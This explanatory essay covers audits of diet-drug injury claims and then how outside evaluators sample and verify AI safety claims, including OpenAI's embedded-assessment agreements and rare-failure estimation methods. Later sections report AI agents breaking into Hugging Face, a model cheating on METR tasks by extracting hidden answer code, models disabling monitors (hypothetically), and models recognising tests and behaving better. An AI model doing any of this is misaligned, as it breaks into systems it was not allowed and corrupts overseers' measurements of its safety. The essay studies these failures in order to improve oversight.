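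Richard Mueller signed the other 25. He spent much longer on each scan, but under a later arrangement the firm owed him $1,500 of his $2,000 fee for a form only when the client received money, or six months after the firm submitted the claim. Since the firm submitted only claims that appeared to qualify, he earned more by finding damage. According to Rice, Mueller and the firm denied that his fees depended on his findings, and both cardiologists called the dispute a difference of medical opinion. The Trust later sued the two cardiologists for fraud, which they denied. In 2002, Bartle ruled only that the readings were unreasonable.

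The settlement let the court order more audits for "good cause". In Order 2640, on 14 November 2002, Bartle barred payment of the 78 claims but allowed the claimants to submit new scans certified by other cardiologists. He also let the Trust audit everything that Crouse and Mueller had signed or would sign, and every claim from the two law firms, whichever doctor had signed it. Including the firms made sense because they had hired both doctors and were deeply involved in filling in the medical forms. He refused to ban them from filing claims, since that could have hurt clients who were really ill.

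On 26 November, Order 2662 extended the audit to every claim. Bartle reasoned that either the epidemiologists had been wrong or many of the claims were illegitimate, and that only auditing all of them could reveal which. But a random sample could have answered that question, and class counsel, the lawyers representing the claimants as a group, had already begun reviewing one. The better reason for a full audit was that the Trust had to decide which people to pay from a limited fund, and a sample could not identify them.

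### How many claims were payable

Several reviews produced estimates of the share of claims that deserved payment:

| Review | Claims covered | Share payable |
|---|---|---|
| Wyeth's expert | 302 described as representative | About 33% |
| Class counsel | Stratified random sample of 500 | About 25% |
| The Trust's audits | Level I and II claims audited | 38% |
| The Trust's revised figure | The same audits, adjusted | 12.5% |

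Class counsel's sample is the easiest to interpret. If it was about as precise as a simple random sample, its margin of error was about four percentage points. Class counsel also had less reason than Wyeth to exaggerate the problem, though they wanted to keep bad claims from using up money meant for their other clients. The reviewers may have applied somewhat different standards, but all found that most claims were not payable.

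The pass rate fell from 38% to 12.5% because of a re-audit. Joseph Kisslo, a cardiologist, reviewed about 1,000 claims that had already passed, and the Trust extrapolated his results to the rest. The two percentages imply that he upheld about a third of the passes. Out of every 100 audited claims, 38 passed but only 12 or 13 should have. If all 62 that failed were bad, the first auditors had caught 62 of about 87 bad claims, a sensitivity of roughly 71%.

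The revised figure is probably too low. Kisslo reread only claims that had passed, so his review could remove claims from the payable list but not add any that the first auditors had wrongly failed. The extrapolation also assumes that his 1,000 claims resembled the other passes, and that he was right whenever he and the first auditor disagreed. In 2005, Bartle used a pass rate of 33% to estimate how many of the Level II claims still waiting would succeed.

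### Worth the cost, but too slow

By Deming's rule, auditing every claim was an easy choice. No measured cost per audit is available, but a later version of the scheme let claimants pay for a repeat review, for at most $2,500. If each audit costs $2,500 and each mistaken payment it prevents is $400,000, auditing every claim breaks even when about 0.6% of claims fail. The failure rate was at least 62%, around a hundred times higher. Even if each audit had cost $25,000, the break-even rate would have been only about 6%.

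The same arithmetic is also an argument against the original 15% cap. If someone drafting the settlement in 2000 had expected just one large claim in a hundred to be unsupported, they could have calculated that checking every large claim would cost less than paying the unsupported ones. They did not need to foresee mass screenings in hotels to work this out.

Deming's rule assumes, however, that the relying party can buy as many checks as it wants. In November 2002 the Trust set itself a target of 2,000 audits a month. Recruiting and training new auditors took almost a year, and in August 2003 the Trust halved the target. It completed between 200 and 700 audits a month. In January 2005, 42,444 claims were still awaiting audit. Auditing them would have taken 21 months at the original target, but Bartle estimated that it would take between 5 and 17 years at the actual rate.

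Faster audits alone would not have saved the fund, because only $1.6 billion of the $2.55 billion remained. The claims still waiting included 40,756 for Level II. If 33% of those passed, at $400,000 each, the Trust would owe about $5.4 billion. Even at the revised pass rate of 12.5%, it would owe about $2 billion.

Efforts to block invalid claims also delayed valid ones. In November 2003, for instance, the Trust asked the court to disqualify all 60,000 scans from one screening company, arguing that no cardiologist had supervised them. Bartle acknowledged that such disputes had unduly delayed valid claims. Meanwhile, people had used their right under the settlement to sue Wyeth instead, filing between 60,000 and 70,000 cases, according to Bartle's later ruling on lawyers' fees (*In re Diet Drugs*, 2008).

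### The replacement of 2005

In March 2005 Bartle approved the Seventh Amendment to the settlement. Wyeth added $1.275 billion, and a separate administrator took over about 40,000 unresolved claims for the two lower levels of damage. The Trust kept the more serious claims, such as those involving heart surgery.

The organisers had lined up 122 cardiologists, each of whom would read 30 scans a month. That comes to 3,660 a month, about five times the Trust's best rate, and would cover 40,000 claims in eleven months. Several changes made the work simpler:

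- The cardiologists made their own reading of each scan and did not defer to the doctor who had signed the form.
- Three senior cardiologists trained them, and they all used the same measuring software.
- They no longer searched medical records for other possible causes of the valve damage, and relied on the scan.
- A claimant who failed could pay for one fresh reading by a different cardiologist, whose decision was final. This replaced hearings before the court.

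Reviewing these claims afresh made sense because so many of the attestations were wrong. But the new scheme gave rejected claimants less protection, because they could no longer argue their case before a judge.

The $1.275 billion was a fixed sum to be shared among the claimants who passed, after expenses and a $2,000 payment to each claimant who failed. Wyeth would therefore pay the same however strict the reviewers were, but any unsupported claim that passed would reduce the payments to other claimants. The sum averages about $32,000 for each of the 40,000 claims, so even if only a quarter passed, the average payment would be far below the earlier $400,000.

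Some objectors complained that they were giving up rights in return for less money. Bartle replied that the old fund would probably run out before paying everyone with a valid claim, and that anyone who disliked the new terms could have stayed under the old ones. Of the roughly 620,000 people the organisers tried to notify, 6,959 chose to stay under the old terms.

By April 2008 the administrator had distributed $317.5 million and was asking the court to release a final $798.8 million, for a total of about $1.116 billion. The scheme had taken more than three years to reach that point, although its designers had expected to finish reading the scans within a year. The number of claimants who passed can't be worked out from the total. The Trust had separately paid about $1.88 billion for valve disease by March 2007, and Wyeth had settled nearly all the lawsuits for $2.3 billion, or around $35,000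 each.

The Trust then faced the opposite problem, a system too large for its work. According to *In re Diet Drugs* (Bartle, 2024), some 42,000 claims went through the settlement between 2006 and 2019, but only sixteen serious claims arrived from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the Trust spent $983,672 on expenses while paying out $1,478,993, and it took about eleven months to pay a claim. About 3,000 people can still claim if they become ill in the next four decades, so in 2023 the court approved another simplification to make reviews cheaper and faster.

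### Auditing claims that had already passed

When Bartle suspended claims processing in May 2004 to prepare for the new scheme, 968 claims had passed the Trust's audit but remained unpaid. The Trust alleged that 580 of them contained deliberate misrepresentations that its auditors had missed. The court ordered the Trust to review these claims again, one by one, and to give each claimant a report of the specific facts behind the accusation. Claimants could contest the result with the Trust and then before the court.

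Tom Yeary and Melanie Groce each expected about $500,000 from claims they filed in 2002. The Trust's auditors passed both claims in early 2004, but Kisslo later reread the claimants' scans and found no reasonable medical basis for either claim. The court's technical adviser agreed. The court denied both claims because they lacked a reasonable medical basis, and it never decided whether Yeary or Groce had misrepresented anything.

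They appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal court above Bartle's. They argued that their own doctors and the Trust's first auditors had all found a reasonable basis for the claims. They also said that the second review broke the settlement, violated their right to due process and went beyond the court's earlier orders.

The appeals court ruled against the claimants in August 2014. *In re Diet Drugs* (Tashima, 2014) held that the settlement expressly let the district court order additional audits, and that the claimants had received notice and a fair chance to respond. The Trust had also provided the reports the district court required and stayed within the scope of its orders. The letters telling Yeary and Groce that they had passed had warned that the Trust might take further steps.

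Three weeks earlier, the same court had rejected an appeal by Elizabeth Lassetter, whose claim had also passed one audit and failed the next. She argued that the judge had in effect let the technical adviser decide for him. Jordan (2014) answered in *In re Diet Drugs* that the adviser relied only on material already submitted and that the judge reviewed the whole record himself.

These rulings settle whether the Trust was allowed to audit twice, but they are weaker evidence that the second audits were more accurate. Two cardiologists had supported each of Yeary's and Groce's claims and two had opposed it. The claims failed even under deferential review, because by that stage the claimants had the burden of proof and had not rebutted the specific faults that Kisslo and the adviser found. The appeals judges asked only whether the lower court had clearly gone wrong. The Trust had also picked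 the 580 claims because it suspected them, so the results cannot be extrapolated to the other 388.

### What one case can teach

The failure rate is a poor guide to other attestations, because few certificates are worth $400,000 and lawyers with a stake in the outcome had chosen and paid many of the cardiologists. The rate also doesn't show how many of the failed readings were dishonest and how many were careless. Claims in the British cancer trial could be checked against a death register, but here the only check was to have other cardiologists look at the same recordings.

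The case also cannot show whether more auditing from the start would have deterred the bad claims, because no comparable settlement had a higher audit rate and the Trust's full audit began only after most of the screening was done. Deterrence seems likely, though, since a law firm has little reason to pay for thousands of doubtful scans if it knows that an independent cardiologist will read each one.

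The case better shows what the Trust could have learned early, and how cheaply. By the end of June 2002, the Trust had paid out more than $775 million. Reviewing a random 60 of its first claims at $2,500 each would have cost $150,000, less than half of one average payment. If those claims were as weak as the later ones, about 40 of the 60 would have failed. The court could then have ordered a full audit before the rush of claims that summer, giving the Trust more time to find cardiologists to carry it out.

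## Safety attestations for AI systems: who makes them and what they cover

Safety attestations for AI systems concern several kinds of fact, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence and decides how much of it an outside evaluator may see. In the diet-drug settlement, by contrast, every claim concerned the same kind of fact, and the file contained the recording that could confirm it.

### Four kinds of claim

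An evaluator might attest that a model performs at a certain level, that a safeguard is in place, that the company followed a procedure, or that some event never happened. These claims need samples from different populations:

| Kind of claim | Example | Population | What a sample would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability or failure rate | The model assists with fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack | Test runs, or logs of real use | Situations unlike the tests or past use |
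| Safeguard in place | A monitor watches every copy of the model running inside the company | Deployed systems | Copies left off the list |
| Process followed | Staff investigated every serious warning before they resumed training | Warnings, training records, staff | Warnings nobody recorded |
| Event that did not happen | No model tried to disable its monitor | Logs of internal use | Anything the logs didn't capture |

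Test runs are the easiest of these to sample, because an evaluator can produce as many as her resources allow, but they represent only the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on narrower evaluations and on observing models in use. No evaluator has a list of the situations a model will meet next year, so no random sample can represent them.

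An evaluator with a complete list of running systems can check a random sample to see whether a safeguard, such as a monitor, is switched on. Random sampling can't establish whether the monitor would stop a determined attacker, because that would require a complete list of possible attacks, and nobody can list those that have yet to be invented. That evidence has to come from attempts to defeat the monitor, and its quality is limited by the skill of the people making them.

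Claims about process are the most similar to injury certificates. The evaluator can pick warnings at random and check whether the files show a real investigation of each. She can also interview twenty engineers chosen at random from the staff.

Sampling is weakest at checking claims that something never happened. Suppose models tried to disable their monitors in 5 of 10 million internal sessions. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of the five. An auditor has to search every session, which in practice means using AI.

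In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation was therefore closer to a full but quick audit than to a careful one.

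AI attestations also go out of date faster than most. A developer can change a model overnight, whereas a broken wrist lasts long enough for the fund to check the X-ray. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the assumptions each finding depends on and letting the finding lapse when one of them stops being true.

### From testing products to examining companies

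Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of such tests to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack computers. The teams used their own methods, and their findings were mostly claims about capability.

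Independent evaluators often had little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with a model called Astra, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had.

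Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, even with more time, tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system, and evaluators cannot assess those procedures by testing only the model.

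METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had already tried examining companies instead of single products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved what it could disclose. METR saw more than before, but readers of the public report had to rely on evidence that the companies had cleared.

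### How much the evaluator takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an evaluator depends on the developer's word. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models. At this level, the evaluator still relies heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

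At AAL-2, the evaluator sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. For instance, she might read the records of a decision to release a model, where an AAL-1 evaluator would accept the company's summary. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, evaluators take progressively less for granted and examine the full range of systems, procedures and risks. They can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion only at AAL-4.

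Brundage and colleagues consider the two upper levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and trial audits to make them workable and affordable. One obstacle is secrecy, because an evaluator at these levels would need to examine material that a company reasonably wants to protect from theft. Some proposed solutions, such as having an AI summarise documents too sensitive to share, are still new. Another obstacle is probably the difficulty of confirming that the company's records are complete. A company could train a model on computers it never mentioned, and inspecting the records it handed over would not reveal this. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to account for all the company's computing power, much as an accountant looks for debts missing from the company's own list.

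### What laws and pledges require

Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers (those building the most capable models) from 2028. This is universal auditing, but only of companies above the law's threshold.

In 2025, the California bill SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteered. Another California bill introduced that year, AB 1405, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join. Neither bill proposed requiring every developer to undergo an audit.

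NPR reports that Europe's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks. There are exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, pledging, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must include. A signatory could therefore keep its pledge with a very narrow audit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the law should require outside evaluations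 and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can now almost dictate the terms.

AI evaluators have to sample, whatever the reason for the evaluation, because nobody can read every training record by hand. In Medicare Advantage audits, the government chooses which patients' records to check. AI evaluators have so far had to negotiate with the developer over which records they can see, and requiring developers to hire an evaluator doesn't by itself change that.

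### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

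**Apollo Research.** According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is to assess:

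- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo had argued for this format in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific claims. This format lets readers see which claims the evaluator failed to confirm.

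The four claims need different evidence. Apollo can run tests to see whether they provoke subversion, and search logs for attempts during internal use. To judge whether training encouraged subversion, Apollo has to work out what behaviour the training rewarded. Cases that would show whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning may never have occurred, so Apollo may have to create some and see whether the monitors catch them, as the injury fund did with planted files.

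UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

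According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and reports from the monitors, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the work is narrower than METR proposed.

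Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

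**Goodfire**'s researchers study the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives an outside relying party little assurance.

These agreements give more access to non-public records than the usual pre-release tests do. None amounts to an AAL-2 audit, because each covers a narrow part of the company's work.

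### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo and Transluce can both publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Each may then tell readers how the removals affected its findings. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to examine. It can report those results to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted findings.

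Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it in writing or if Apollo found the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

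There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and a company would not want gossip published as a finding. But an "attestation" here differs from a doctor's certificate because OpenAI is vouching for a statement about itself. Independent confirmation, the alternative, often depends on records that OpenAI controls. The injury fund would be in a similar position if it could use a receptionist's tip about a doctor only when the doctor confirmed it or handed over files proving it.

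### The dispute over access

Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff. None can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If Apollo is contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

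Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. Transluce describes this as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is a normal precaution for people handling secret material. This screening would be a serious problem if OpenAI used it to keep out its harshest critics.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

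The disagreement sharpened in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of not granting the access it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. He said OpenAI understood the assessment's entire scope to be part of one model's training. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

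Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the access was limited. Even on Chen's account, one run is weak evidence for a claim about how OpenAI's models behave in general.

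Anthropic's programme raises a different concern, a possible conflict of interest. In mid-September the company announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside it with employee-like access, which sounds broader than anything OpenAI has offered. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR notes that neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that such a conflict can limit the value of wide access, since audit firms there reported far more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

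Nonprofits face such pressures too. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Sampling from records the company has chosen

If the developer decides which records go on the evaluator's list, even a perfectly random draw reveals nothing about the rest.

Suppose a developer has logs of a million internal sessions and gives an evaluator access to 200,000 of them. The evaluator reads a random 3,000 and finds no attempt by a model to disable its monitor. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident that such attempts occur in fewer than about 0.1% of the 200,000 sessions. Reading all 200,000 would remove the sampling error, but she would still have no statistical evidence about the other 800,000.

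She might argue that the closed sessions are probably similar to the open ones. How convincing this is depends on why the developer closed them. If it left out sessions because they contained customers' medical records, the models may well have behaved the same way in both groups. If it left them out to protect its newest model, the argument is much weaker, because the newest model is the most likely to do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI's promise not to withhold information for being unfavourable is welcome but incomplete, because a company can have an honest reason for secrecy that still hides the riskiest records, and an evaluator who can't see those records can't check the reason.

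Choosing OpenAI's largest training run has a similar limitation. Examining that run first makes sense if larger runs carry more risk, and METR can draw a fair sample within it. But OpenAI did not pick the run at random, so METR cannot extrapolate a clean result to OpenAI's other runs.

An evaluator would learn more if she sampled from a list of all one million sessions and let the developer withhold particular ones. Suppose she draws 3,000 and the developer withholds 60. If the other 2,940 are clean, the failure rate in her sample is between zero and 2%, depending on what the 60 contain. That is less precise than she would like, but it applies to all one million sessions, and readers can see how much uncertainty the withheld sessions add. The developer would have to reveal how many sessions there were, but not what most of them contained.

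Publishing refused requests, as Transluce plans to do, achieves part of this. But an evaluator can request only records that she knows or suspects exist. Employees are among the few people who could tell her about a training run or a set of logs missing from the list, so restrictions on talking to them can weaken her sample before she draws it.

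## Testing an AI attestation by sampling the system and its records

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, she needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident. If each run is a long task that costs $10 in computing, the test costs $3 million. Even a model that meets this standard could give dangerous help nearly 10,000 times in a billion uses.

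Published tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions one that found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. If those runs were a fair sample, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the misgrading rate is below about one in 900.

Asking each question once can also make a model look safer than it is, because models generate their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each.

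### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Several recent methods make failures more common, count them, and then correct the count for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then calculate how much more likely the altered model was than the original to write each harmful answer, and give that answer proportionally less weight, a technique called importance sampling.

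Suppose the altered model answers harmfully in 50 of 500 runs, and it was 1,000 times more likely than the original model to give each of those answers. Together, the 50 answers then count as 0.05 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of thousands of runs. Henderson and colleagues' proposal for tax audits uses the same principle by selecting risky returns more often but giving each one less weight.

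Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. If the original occasionally leaks a password but the altered model almost never does, the sample will probably contain no leaks. For this reason, the estimate in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tests was about 1% of the true rate.

Their own method, ALE, starts from two versions of a model, one from before some safety training and one from after. Comparing them shows how the training changed the model's choice of words. The researchers push the model in the opposite direction until failures are common, and judge about 1,000 runs at that point. From the probabilities of the failing answers, they calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the model moves back towards its trained state. They assume each further step cuts the rate by the same factor. This assumption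 can fail, and their two worst estimates for longer pieces of code were about an eighth of the true rate and five times the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to make a rare event more likely, then apply importance sampling. They estimate rates as low as one in a billion, but only in small models and for events whose rates they could also estimate independently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and use its internal signals to direct more of their sampling to partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

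Users will send far more prompts than any evaluator can test, and a few of those prompts may be much riskier than the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the ten riskiest to project how risky the worst prompt in a larger set will be. The projection assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who studies the model and adapts would break that assumption.

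| Method | What the tester needs | Accuracy in the researchers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Access to the model's internal signals | Matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | The ability to retrain the model | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, on average, for rates below 1 in 10 million |
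| Jones and colleagues | The chance of a harmful answer to each test prompt | 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten, for 100 times as many prompts |

An evaluator who uses these methods should leave a margin for their errors. If her estimates are usually within a factor of three, she should certify a rate below one in 100,000 only when her estimate is one in 300,000 or lower. She should also be cautious about applying the published accuracy to the largest models, since Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one small model on short pieces of code.

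Most of the methods also need access that an ordinary customer lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception that needs only prompts and answers. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, searches for similar prompts with results at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, reaching the target level after four rounds implies a rate of about one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But a computer assembled the prompts, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

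### Tests that resemble real use

All these calculations treat the test runs as a fair sample of the uses the certificate covers. If the evaluator runs one question 300,000 times, she learns a great deal about that question but little about others. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator would do better to run 300,000 different prompts drawn at random from real use.

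After a model update, the old runs are evidence about a different product. Failure rates can also drift when the developer changes the instructions that accompany every prompt, or when users ask for different things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next.

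OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. The researchers removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and used an AI grader to look for misbehaviour. After release, they compared their forecasts with what the new model did. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

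Some errors were much larger. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, and they expect to reduce those differences. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The forecasts did better on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, which developers most need to know about.

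Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. When the researchers replayed a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a rough check.

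### Models that recognise tests

Realism matters even more if a model can detect when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It identified nearly all the traditional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It rarely labelled real conversations as tests, and did so about as rarely for replayed ones.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but if it behaves better, the evaluator's estimate of its failure rate can be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real uses, recognises 99% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. In 300,000 test runs, it will fail to recognise about 3,000 and misbehave in about three of those. The evaluator will report a failure rate of about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low. Running more tests would make her more confident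 in this figure without correcting it.

Realistic tests are harder to build for AI agents, which search files, run programs and send messages. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate those systems' responses, with access to the original files and records of past responses. When an AI judge was shown a real run and a simulated one, it identified the real one only about half the time, no better than guessing. This is encouraging, but a more capable model might still be able to tell the difference.

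### How to score a model that cheats

Deciding what counts as a success can matter more than the number of runs. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

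| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Under the standard method, sampling error leaves the estimate somewhere between 5 and 40 hours, a factor of eight. Counting runs that involved cheating as successes instead of failures raises the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Running the tasks again would narrow the range but wouldn't settle how to count those runs.

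The right way to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim being tested. Cheating is a failure if a customer wants to know whether the model will do the work it was given, but if a government wants to know how dangerous the model could be, counting a clever break-in as a failure may understate the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the remaining tasks were no longer a fair sample.

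METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own evidence, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, because the same monitoring might catch something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to hide it. A low failure rate is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator has separate evidence that the monitors work.

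### Rerunning a sample of outputs

A safety certificate means little if the developer serves the public a different model from the one that was tested. A verifier can look for this by sampled recomputation. She picks recorded outputs at random, runs the same prompts through a trusted copy of the certified model, and compares the results. If the provider altered 0.1% of its outputs, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered output, whether the provider produced a million outputs or a trillion.

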